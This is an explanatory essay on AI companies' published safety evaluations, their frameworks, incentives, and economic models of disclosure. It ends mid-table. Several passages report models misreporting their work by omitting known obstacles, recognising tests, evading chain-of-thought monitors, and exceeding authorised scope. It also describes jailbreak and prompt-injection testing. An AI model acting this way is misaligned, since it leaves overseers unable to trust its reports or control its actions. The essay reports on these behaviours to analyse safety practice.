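# How AI companies use published safety evaluations to govern and certify themselves

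## The safety documents that AI companies publish

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad behaviour, such as misleading users. These tests are called safety evaluations. The companies publish some of the results, describe the tests, and give their own conclusion about whether the model is safe enough to release. Regulators, business customers and journalists rely on these publications, often without any outsider having repeated the tests.

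Companies began publishing safety documents voluntarily, and laws in some places now require parts of the practice. Companies use the same documents to inform outsiders, set rules for themselves and vouch for their products, and readers can easily mistake one purpose for another.

### Five kinds of publication

The best known kind is the *system card*, a report that a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some companies call it a "model card" or "model report". OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of the company's work to understand and mitigate the models' risks. Companies normally publish the card on the day the model launches. When a model joins an existing family, the company may publish a shorter document instead. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes sections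 on jailbreaks, health advice and alignment.

Cards differ a good deal between companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews them at length, called the GPT-5.6 card a light read, and wrote in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI leaves out much of what Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, includes in its cards. Companies can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 and had six entries in its change log by the end of the month. In one of them, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A citation to a card therefore needs the version's date as well as the title.

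A *safety framework* is a company's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, which results require stronger safeguards, and who decides. The company applies it to successive models and revises it occasionally, not with each launch. Its core is a set of thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework, and its top two levels are High and Critical. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out what Critical means for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement.

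A *risk report* is a longer argument about the total risk from a company's models, including those it uses only internally. A card covers a model test by test, whereas a risk report starts from a feared outcome and gives the reasons for thinking it unlikely. Anthropic published an early example in October 2025, a pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage of their own accord. The report mainly discussed Claude Opus 4, which had launched months earlier.

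The remaining two kinds need not accompany a launch. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 sample conversations and scoring criteria written by physicians. Some companies release testing software instead. Anthropic's Petri, also from 2025, uses one AI model to question another in many simulated conversations and a further model to grade the transcripts. A *methods paper* explains how a type of test works and why it should measure what its designers intend. *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (2024), by Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes four such tests, including one that checks whether a model can steer a person towards a wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Outsiders who have the benchmark or the tool can run it on any model they can access, whereas readers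 of a system card usually have only the score.

### What the GPT-6.2 card contains

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, covers both models.

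The card begins with a change log, a safety overview, a section on training data and an account of how OpenAI uses the two models internally. The next part, the "Preparedness Assessment", links the card to the framework. It covers three categories of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's capacity to do AI research and so speed up the development of its successors. Within each category, OpenAI separates the evaluations that bear on a named threshold from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which tests were meant to count towards the decision.

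A long part on safeguards follows, beginning with threat modeling, which means working out who could do harm with the model and how. According to the outline in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this part then covers resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse), protection against distillation (training a rival model on this one's outputs), and security controls. Two further parts cover the models' behaviour towards users and alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developers and users intend.

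OpenAI's decisions on the thresholds, which Mowshowitz quotes from the card, were these:

| Category | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High |

Astra was the first model that OpenAI had released to the public at the High level for self-improvement. The overview lists this among seven headline findings, four of which are unwelcome for the company, so the card is more than an advertisement. Both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI had also found that they resisted jailbreaks less well, and had adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it may be undergoing a test. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors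 that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting the self-improvement rating but doubted that the added safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

### Result, method and safety claim

A card mixes results, methods and safety claims, which readers often confuse. A result is the outcome of a test. The method is everything that produced the result, including the tasks, the software around the model, which safeguards were on, the number of attempts and the grader. A safety claim is the company's conclusion, for instance that a model is below a threshold.

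One of OpenAI's tests from September 2026 shows all three. An incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing. In response, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when a task is very difficult or impossible. The result was that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without OpenAI's production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The claim was that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model". OpenAI rightly presented the test as only one of its ways of checking this claim, since it covers one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of situation. Six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limits, noting that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

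Such qualifications often disappear when a claim is repeated. The card's summary includes a sentence directing readers to the limits that evaluation awareness places on the alignment results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a web page that otherwise repeats the summary almost word for word, omits that sentence. Press reports can be even shorter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gave the new models' ratings the morning after the launch but mentioned none of the tests behind them.

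The same model can score very differently on the same test depending on the software it runs in. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which a model has to find its way through unfamiliar environments. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in software that OpenAI had built and 62.7% in the benchmark's default software. OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so the model could reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Both scores are accurate, though they measure ability and not safety. The same problem can arise in tests of dangerous ability, where a tester who uses only the default setup may place a model below a threshold that it would cross with better software. Trying to draw out a model's full ability during a test is called elicitation.

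Scoring rules matter as much, because two percentages in the same chapter of a card can describe quite different degrees of safety. For prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, OpenAI averaged over queries and reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. For jailbreak attackers who adapt to the model's answers, it used a harsher rule, under which the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts an attacker is allowed. If attempts were independent and the model gave way to a share *p* of them, its pass rate would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that resists 99% of single attempts would then withstand 100 attempts only about 37% of the time.

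The choice of test items also affects comparisons. OpenAI assembled one set of jailbreak prompts from attacks aimed at its past models, and it acknowledges in the card that those models were therefore expected to score lower. The new model's lead on that set shows that it resists attacks known to work on its predecessors. To test whether the improvement extended to other attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of the new model's training.

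Claims also vary in strength. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity. Some weeks later, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, and by the September launch it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra "meets" that threshold. The first two statements are decisions to take precautions under uncertainty, and only the third is a finding about what the model can do, so it would be inaccurate to report all three as findings.

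### Publishing, self-governance and self-certification

Other industries have long had standard terms for who assesses a product. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines them in ISO/IEC 17000, its vocabulary standard for conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. A first-party assessor is the product's supplier. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a bank does when it tests a model before buying access. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product.

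By these definitions, a system card is mainly a first-party assessment, though outsiders often contribute. OpenAI worked with the testing firm Gray Swan on some of the attacks on GPT-6 Astra, and the GPT-6.2 card includes findings by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An outsider's contribution counts as an independent assessment only if the outsider does not depend on the company and can reach and publish an unfavourable finding.

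ISO reserves the word "certification" for third parties. It calls a supplier's own statement that its product meets a requirement a "declaration", and the standard ISO/IEC 17050 sets out what a supplier's declaration of conformity must contain. The supplier must identify itself and the product, list the standards or other requirements that the product meets, and have an authorised person sign. "Self-certification", strictly a contradiction in ISO's terms, is the everyday name for such a declaration, which others accept without prior outside approval.

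Publishing a result, governing oneself by a framework and self-certifying are separate activities. A company that publishes a result commits itself to the result's accuracy and to little else. OpenAI, for example, published the figures of 48% and 0% without naming a pass mark. A company governs itself by a framework when it lets results determine what it does next. After OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level, its framework called for safeguards even on use inside the company, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply. A company could do all of this without publishing anything. A company self-certifies when it assures other people that a product meets a stated requirement, in a form that they can rely on and hold the company to.

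In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that it had put safeguards in place to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, which reads much like a supplier's declaration that its product conforms to a specification. But OpenAI also wrote the requirement, chose the tests and judged the outcome. ISO's terms allow a supplier to declare conformity with its own specification, though the declaration is only as good as the specification, and in this case OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

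### From model cards to the Seoul commitments

The first of these documents was the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a page or two to each trained model, stating its intended uses, the data behind it and its performance for different groups of people. Its worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a program that scores comments for toxicity. The paper addressed uneven performance rather than catastrophic risk. A model might work well on average but badly for, say, older women, and a developer who picked it up for a new purpose would have no way of knowing.

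OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, ran to about 60 pages and focused on what the model might do rather than how it was made. It described how an early version responded when asked for help with weapons, fraud or abuse, and how much this changed after further training. More than 50 outside experts tested the model. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did a first check of whether it could copy itself and acquire resources, and found it ineffective at doing so. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, architecture or training data, some of which a 2019-style model card would have listed near the top.

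In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models, and to publish reports on significant public releases covering safety evaluations and limitations. The reporting promise applied only to models more powerful than the best then available.

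AI companies then began publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI says this was well before any model came near the abilities that now trigger the upper thresholds. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Companies have kept these promises unevenly. The commitments also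 let each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could both honour them while releasing models with very different levels of risk.

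## Why companies publish their tests and results

Revealing a bad test result can hurt a company. Companies say they publish anyway for reasons such as warning people who need to prepare for a new danger. Critics suspect other motives, such as attracting customers. Most of these motives came up in the argument over an announcement Anthropic made in April 2026.

### The Claude Mythos Preview announcement

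On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

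Anthropic's stated aim was to warn defenders. It expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, perhaps to less careful users, and wanted the owners of important software to make repairs first. It gave access to the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic could have told these partners in confidence, but a public warning also reached other defenders, and the technical post published the same day ended with advice for them.

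The warning led to much defensive work. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. Flaws must also be fixed, however, and in April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found.

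A second stated aim was to let specialists examine the tests. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote the technical post *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* for researchers and practitioners who wanted to understand exactly how Anthropic had tested the model. They placed the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used a final copy to filter out trivial reports. In one comparison, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

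Carlini and colleagues could not publish most of their evidence, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a document, and even a small change to the document yields a different string. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainer. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact text in April. Until then, readers could not tell from a hash whether the flaw was real or serious. Their only evidence on severity was a sample of 198 of the model's bug reports, reviewed by security professionals whom Anthropic had hired. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's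 severity rating in 89% of them.

Outsiders did examine the main claim. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in the institute's own tests, the model was a step up from earlier ones, most clearly in simulated multi-step attacks. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to see whether the model was overhyped, and judged it a major advance in exploit development.

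### Customers, staff and "fear-based marketing"

Two weeks after the announcement, Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's closest competitor, OpenAI, called Anthropic's presentation of the model "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing it to building a bomb and then offering to sell a shelter for $100 million, but only to customers the seller had picked. He acknowledged that some of the safety concerns were real. His comparison was unfair in one respect, since $100 million was the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away.

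The announcement had some features of a product launch. On the same page as the warning, Anthropic displayed the model's record scores on coding tasks and listed prices of $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) the model reads and $125 per million it writes, which partners would pay once their free credits ran out. The 244-page system card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Serazio (2026) argues more generally in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can also advertise the technology's power.

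The blogger Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this explanation. Alexander points out that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, years before the company existed. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. But a sincere warning can also sell a product, so it is weaker evidence of why a company publishes a particular result with particular charts and prices beside it.

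Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, offers another check on the marketing explanation. American law requires this document before a firm sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the prospectus warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that the document mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. If talk of danger reliably attracted money, Anthropic would have had good reason to give it more space there, though perhaps such talk worries shareholders even if it impresses customers.

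A reputation for candour can also help companies recruit. According to The State of AI, an online publication, the researcher Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon resigned that September, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", so staff who join a company for its reputation can also hold the company to it.

### Liability and regulation

Publication could also bring legal protection. Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The bill, which OpenAI supports, would shield developers of the most advanced models from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as mass deaths. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI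 companies from lawsuits*). OpenAI already publishes such reports, so it would have to do little more to meet the second condition. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass.

Anthropic backs a much stricter rival bill in Illinois, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and set up a system for reporting incidents. It would also make them liable when their models seriously harm a child. But both bills rely on documents that the companies write themselves, so a company that already has staff and routines for producing them will find either bill easier to comply with than a newcomer would.

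Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how legislators in California and New York, and the drafters of the EU's code of practice, built their requirements around frameworks that companies had already published voluntarily. According to Gallagher, they had to work with the industry's existing approach to get anything passed. Anthropic endorsed the California law, SB 53, saying it would make every developer explain how it evaluates and reduces risk. That is a reasonable public argument, and it also suits Anthropic, which already bears the expense and would like its competitors to bear it too.

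Besides criticizing the marketing, Altman suggested that fear helps justify keeping AI in the hands of a small, supposedly trustworthy group. In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic invited other companies to help set industry standards and proposed that an independent body might eventually take over the large cybersecurity projects. These proposals fit poorly with a plan to keep control, though Anthropic chose the group's first members.

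### Benchmarks and testing tools

Outsiders can use a released benchmark or testing tool to check the company's scores, test its competitors' models, and find mistakes in the questions or the grading. Releasing a test also saves money for university groups and small companies, which can download the finished benchmark instead of paying experts to write good test items.

Whoever designs a test decides what counts as good behaviour. For HealthBench, OpenAI chose which kinds of conversation to include and how to combine the physicians' criteria into a score. Other developers that report HealthBench scores adopt those choices. Users of Anthropic's Petri can write their own scenarios, but if they keep its standard grading, they measure their models against Anthropic's list of bad behaviours.

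OpenAI has tried to influence testing methods more directly. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), it described how it thinks outside evaluators should work and said it hoped to inform national and international standards. Much of its advice concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test. OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' abilities to include at least a baseline run in Codex, its coding agent. It also suggests a version of Codex, whose code is public, as a common harness for comparing coding agents from different companies.

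For OpenAI's own models, this advice can work against the company's interests, because a baseline run in Codex makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed its earlier work. Comparisons between companies are more delicate because, as OpenAI concedes, a common harness that lacks features a model needs can understate what that model can do. If evaluators adopted Codex as the common harness, they would be testing competitors' models in software that OpenAI had designed.

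A standard's omissions also affect what people pay attention to. OpenAI's guidance covers dangerous abilities, the strength of safeguards and comparisons between models, but in a footnote OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. A regulator who copied the guidance would have detailed rules for testing whether a model can break into a network, but very little on testing whether it would do so unprompted.

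### The costs of candour

Bad news that makes headlines can cause a company trouble later. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company had first considered such models too dangerous to release, which made the launch look like a reversal. But Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer Mythos-class models widely, once it had better safeguards.

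Governments also read the warnings. During a standoff between Anthropic and the US administration in June 2026, cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected intervention because a company that builds something powerful enough to scare people will attract the government's interest. He thought the episode would discourage research and might make OpenAI hesitate before its own releases.

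Published findings can also help people who sue. Under SB 3444, a company would lose its protection if it had acted recklessly. To prove recklessness, a plaintiff would want to show that the company knew of the danger, and a system card that describes the danger is good evidence. The same report could therefore help a company meet one condition of the shield while making it harder to meet the other, that it did not act recklessly. Similarly, a warning in a prospectus makes it hard for shareholders who read it before buying to claim that the company hid the risk, but it also records what the company's managers knew.

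A company's own safety framework can give it more reason to avoid finding that a model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally required the company to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. As Gallagher recounts, Karnofsky later wrote that these rules had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because finding such abilities could force a ruinous slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

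Published results may also inform competitors. A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its model has probably built a strong model, so its warning can alert others that they are falling behind. One week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving security professionals access to its models. But the programme had been running since February, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cautions that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is a clearer case in mathematics, where OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

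### A model of warnings that spur a rival

Ding's paper models this last drawback as a game between two laboratories, a sender and a rival. The sender tests its model and may find evidence of a dangerous ability that outsiders can verify. It then either publishes a warning or stays silent. If it publishes, defenders take precautions, such as patching software. The rival sees whether there was a warning and either keeps to its research schedule or accelerates.

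The sender also knows whether its research has passed a technical milestone. In the advanced state, *H*, it has, but the rival still has a chance of catching up. In the less advanced state, *L*, it has not. A warning proves that the danger exists but does not directly show which state the sender is in. However, advanced laboratories find dangerous abilities more often, so the rival can infer from a warning that *H* is more likely.

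| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Probability that a sender with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
| *u* | Lowest probability of an advanced sender at which accelerating pays the rival | 0.4 |
| *b* | Sender's benefit from publishing, including precautions by defenders and any outside reward | 1.4, then 2.1 |
| *k* | Sender's cost of publishing, such as checking the evidence and removing details useful to attackers | Varies from 0 to *C* |
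| *C* | Highest possible cost of publishing | 5 |
| *K_L*, *K_H* | Loss to a less advanced or an advanced sender if the rival accelerates | 1 and 2 |
| *x* | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | Follows from the rest |
| *z_L*, *z_H* | Share of dangerous findings that less advanced or advanced senders publish | Follows from the rest |

The threshold *u* comes from the rival's gains and costs. Accelerating earns the rival *v_H* if the sender is advanced and a smaller amount, *v_L*, if it is not. It costs *c* in any case, plus *h* once a warning has confirmed the danger, because rushing has become riskier. Accelerating therefore pays only if the probability that the sender is advanced is at least

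*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v_L*) / (*v_H* − *v_L*).

An advanced sender that publishes gains *b*, pays *k*, and expects to lose *x* × *K_H* to the rival's response. It publishes if *k* is no more than *b* − *x* × *K_H*. Since *k* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *C*, advanced senders publish a share *z_H* = (*b* − *x* × *K_H*) / *C* of their dangerous findings. The formula for *z_L* is the same with *K_L* in place of *K_H*. After a warning, Bayes' rule gives the rival's belief that the sender is advanced:

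*q* × *z_H* / (*q* × *z_H* + (1 − *q*) × *z_L*).

Suppose that *b* is 1.4. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of sender would publish 28% of their findings. A warning would then leave the rival's belief that the sender is advanced at 0.6, above the threshold of 0.4, so the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated after a warning, an advanced sender would lose 2 to gain 1.4, so it would publish nothing. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and the rival would do better not to accelerate. The only equilibrium is for the rival to accelerate after half of all warnings. Advanced senders then publish 8% of their findings and less advanced ones 18%, which puts the rival's belief at exactly 0.4, where it is indifferent between accelerating and not.

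Ding proves that, when *q* is greater than *u*, the rival accelerates with probability *x* = *b* / *b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*).

When *q* is no greater than *u*, the rival never accelerates. With the numbers in the table, *b*† is 2.8. Suppose a government pays laboratories to publish more warnings, which raises *b* to 2.1.

| | *b* = 1.4 | *b* = 2.1 |
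|---|---|---|
| Rival accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Advanced senders publish | 8% | 12% |
| Less advanced senders publish | 18% | 27% |
| Rival's belief that the sender is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of all dangerous findings that senders publish | 12% | 18% |
| Share of all dangerous findings that lead to acceleration | 6% | 13.5% |

The reward leads advanced laboratories that had kept quiet to issue warnings. If the rival still accelerated only half the time, its belief that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would rise to about 0.51, and it would want to accelerate after every warning. Instead, it accelerates more often than before, which deters just enough advanced laboratories to bring its belief back to 0.4. An official who counted the warnings would see 50% more of them, from the same mix of laboratories as before, and might call the policy a success, even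 though the share of dangerous findings that speed up the race would have more than doubled.

The net effect on safety depends on how much the precautions help. In Ding's illustration, precautions after a warning lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration raises it by 4. Given the figures above, each warning at *b* = 1.4 cuts the risk by 1 point on average (3 minus half of 4). At *b* = 2.1, the two effects cancel out, and with any larger reward, warnings raise the risk on average.

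Ding also shows that if a sender's only benefit from publishing is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings must reduce the risk overall, because otherwise it would have no reason to publish them. This is no longer guaranteed if the sender also gains publicity, legal protection or a subsidy. Altman's charge of marketing and the Illinois liability shield concern such rewards, so they matter even if every published warning is true.

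Confidential reporting reduces the problem. Suppose that the sender's benefit from a public warning, *b*, is 2.1, and that the sender can also report privately to defenders for a benefit of 1.9. Advanced senders then split between the two channels, and the rival accelerates after only 10% of public warnings. Less advanced senders report 40% of their findings and advanced senders report 38%, far more than before. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.4.

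Ding's results depend on several assumptions. Advanced laboratories hold back more because they lose more when the rival accelerates; if *K_H* equalled *K_L*, both kinds would publish equally often. The rival must also have a real chance of catching up, since otherwise news of the sender's progress would discourage it. Ding assumes that the rival would keep to its schedule if it heard nothing, which may not describe companies that are already working as fast as they can. The belief stays at exactly 0.4 because the rival has a single threshold. If rivals' costs varied, a larger reward would raise the belief somewhat, though by less than if rivals did not respond. The even spread of publishing costs, by contrast, mainly simplifies the arithmetic, and Ding obtains the same pattern with many other distributions.

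The Mythos announcement only partly fits Ding's model. The sender in that model reveals nothing directly about its progress, but Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside its warning, so OpenAI did not need to infer much. Ding also assumes that the rival can verify the danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* covers the case in which the rival cannot, and may suspect that the warning is exaggerated. Even strong evidence may then fail to produce joint action, and warnings are most credible to rivals that are close to being able to check the evidence themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic was still withholding the details of almost all the flaws it had found, so competitors could still suspect it of exaggerating.

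## What an outsider can learn from results a company chose to publish

Rivals read published safety results, but so do customers and regulators, who want to know how safe the model is. The company chose which results they see. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly as it affects investors, and their models help explain when a favourable result should reassure readers and when a missing one should worry them.

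### Why silence can count as bad news

Suppose a company has tested its model and knows the result, publishing is free, and anyone can verify what the company publishes. The company can withhold the result but cannot lie about it. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that silence would not help a company with poor results. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes the outcome as full revelation of the evidence.

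Economists call the argument *unraveling*. Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and that only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer would then expect a silent student to have about 2.9, the middle of the remaining range, so a student with 3.5 would do better to reveal it. Once everyone above 2.9 does so, the employer's estimate for silent students falls to 2.45, which gives students between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to reveal their grades too. This continues until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) surveys such models, in which sellers use verifiable information to influence buyers.

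If AI companies met these conditions, governments would hardly need to require disclosure. If a system card covered cyberattacks and biological weapons but skipped self-improvement, readers would assume the worst about self-improvement, and the company would publish the result to correct them. But readers can rarely repeat the tests in a system card, so a company could overstate a result. The main deterrents are the risk of exposure and, in some places, legal penalties for false statements. Unraveling can also fail for other reasons, even when companies tell the truth.

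### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of publishing, *c*. A company now publishes only results above some threshold, *T*. At the threshold it is indifferent, which means that its result minus the cost equals what readers assume about a silent company:

*T* − *c* = average of all results below *T*.

If every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average on the right is *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, companies withhold results below 0.2, and readers correctly infer that silent companies have an average quality of 0.1. A company with a quality of 0.15 stays silent because publishing would raise readers' estimate by only 0.05, which is less than the cost. At a cost of 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

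Publishing details can have several drawbacks for AI companies. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, releasing exact prompts and attack templates makes misuse easier. It also weakens the benchmark, because outsiders can no longer be sure that developers did not train their models on the prompts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that a company could prompt competitors to race by reporting a sudden increase in the computing power it devotes to AI research. High-level summaries can limit the damage to a company's reputation, but regulators may still find the underlying practices worrying.

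Smith mentions the common criticism that Verrecchia's model assumes the same disclosure cost whatever the result. In safety testing, the harm from publishing depends on the result. A reassuring result does little harm, whereas the details of a dangerous one may help attackers, as with the unpatched flaws that Anthropic held back in April 2026. Readers therefore cannot easily tell whether a company withheld a result out of prudence or embarrassment, since both motives are stronger when the result is bad. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends publishing summary results and giving the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers, which makes disclosure less harmful while still letting someone check the evidence.

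*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that every company can still choose to disclose its results when disclosure has a fixed cost, if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Silence would then suggest to readers a result so bad that even companies with mediocre results will pay to rule it out. By the same reasoning, readers who thought a missing test might conceal a catastrophic danger could push companies to disclose the test's results, but only if those readers were prepared to act on their suspicion, for instance by refusing to buy the model.

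### Doubt about whether a result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers often withhold information even when competitors could not use it. In Dye's model, outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and hope outsiders assume there is nothing to disclose.

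Suppose again that every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and let *e* be the probability that the company has a test result. Silent companies then include a share 1 − *e* of all companies that have no result, whose average quality is 1/2, and a share *e* × *T* that are hiding a result below *T*, whose average quality is *T*/2. Readers cannot tell them apart, so they assume the average for both groups together:

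((1 − *e*)/2 + *e* × *T*²/2) / ((1 − *e*) + *e* × *T*).

A company with a result of exactly *T* does equally well whether it publishes the result or withholds it, so this average must equal *T*. Solving for *T* gives *T* = √(1 − *e*) / (1 + √(1 − *e*)).

| Probability that the company has a result | It hides results below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
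| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |

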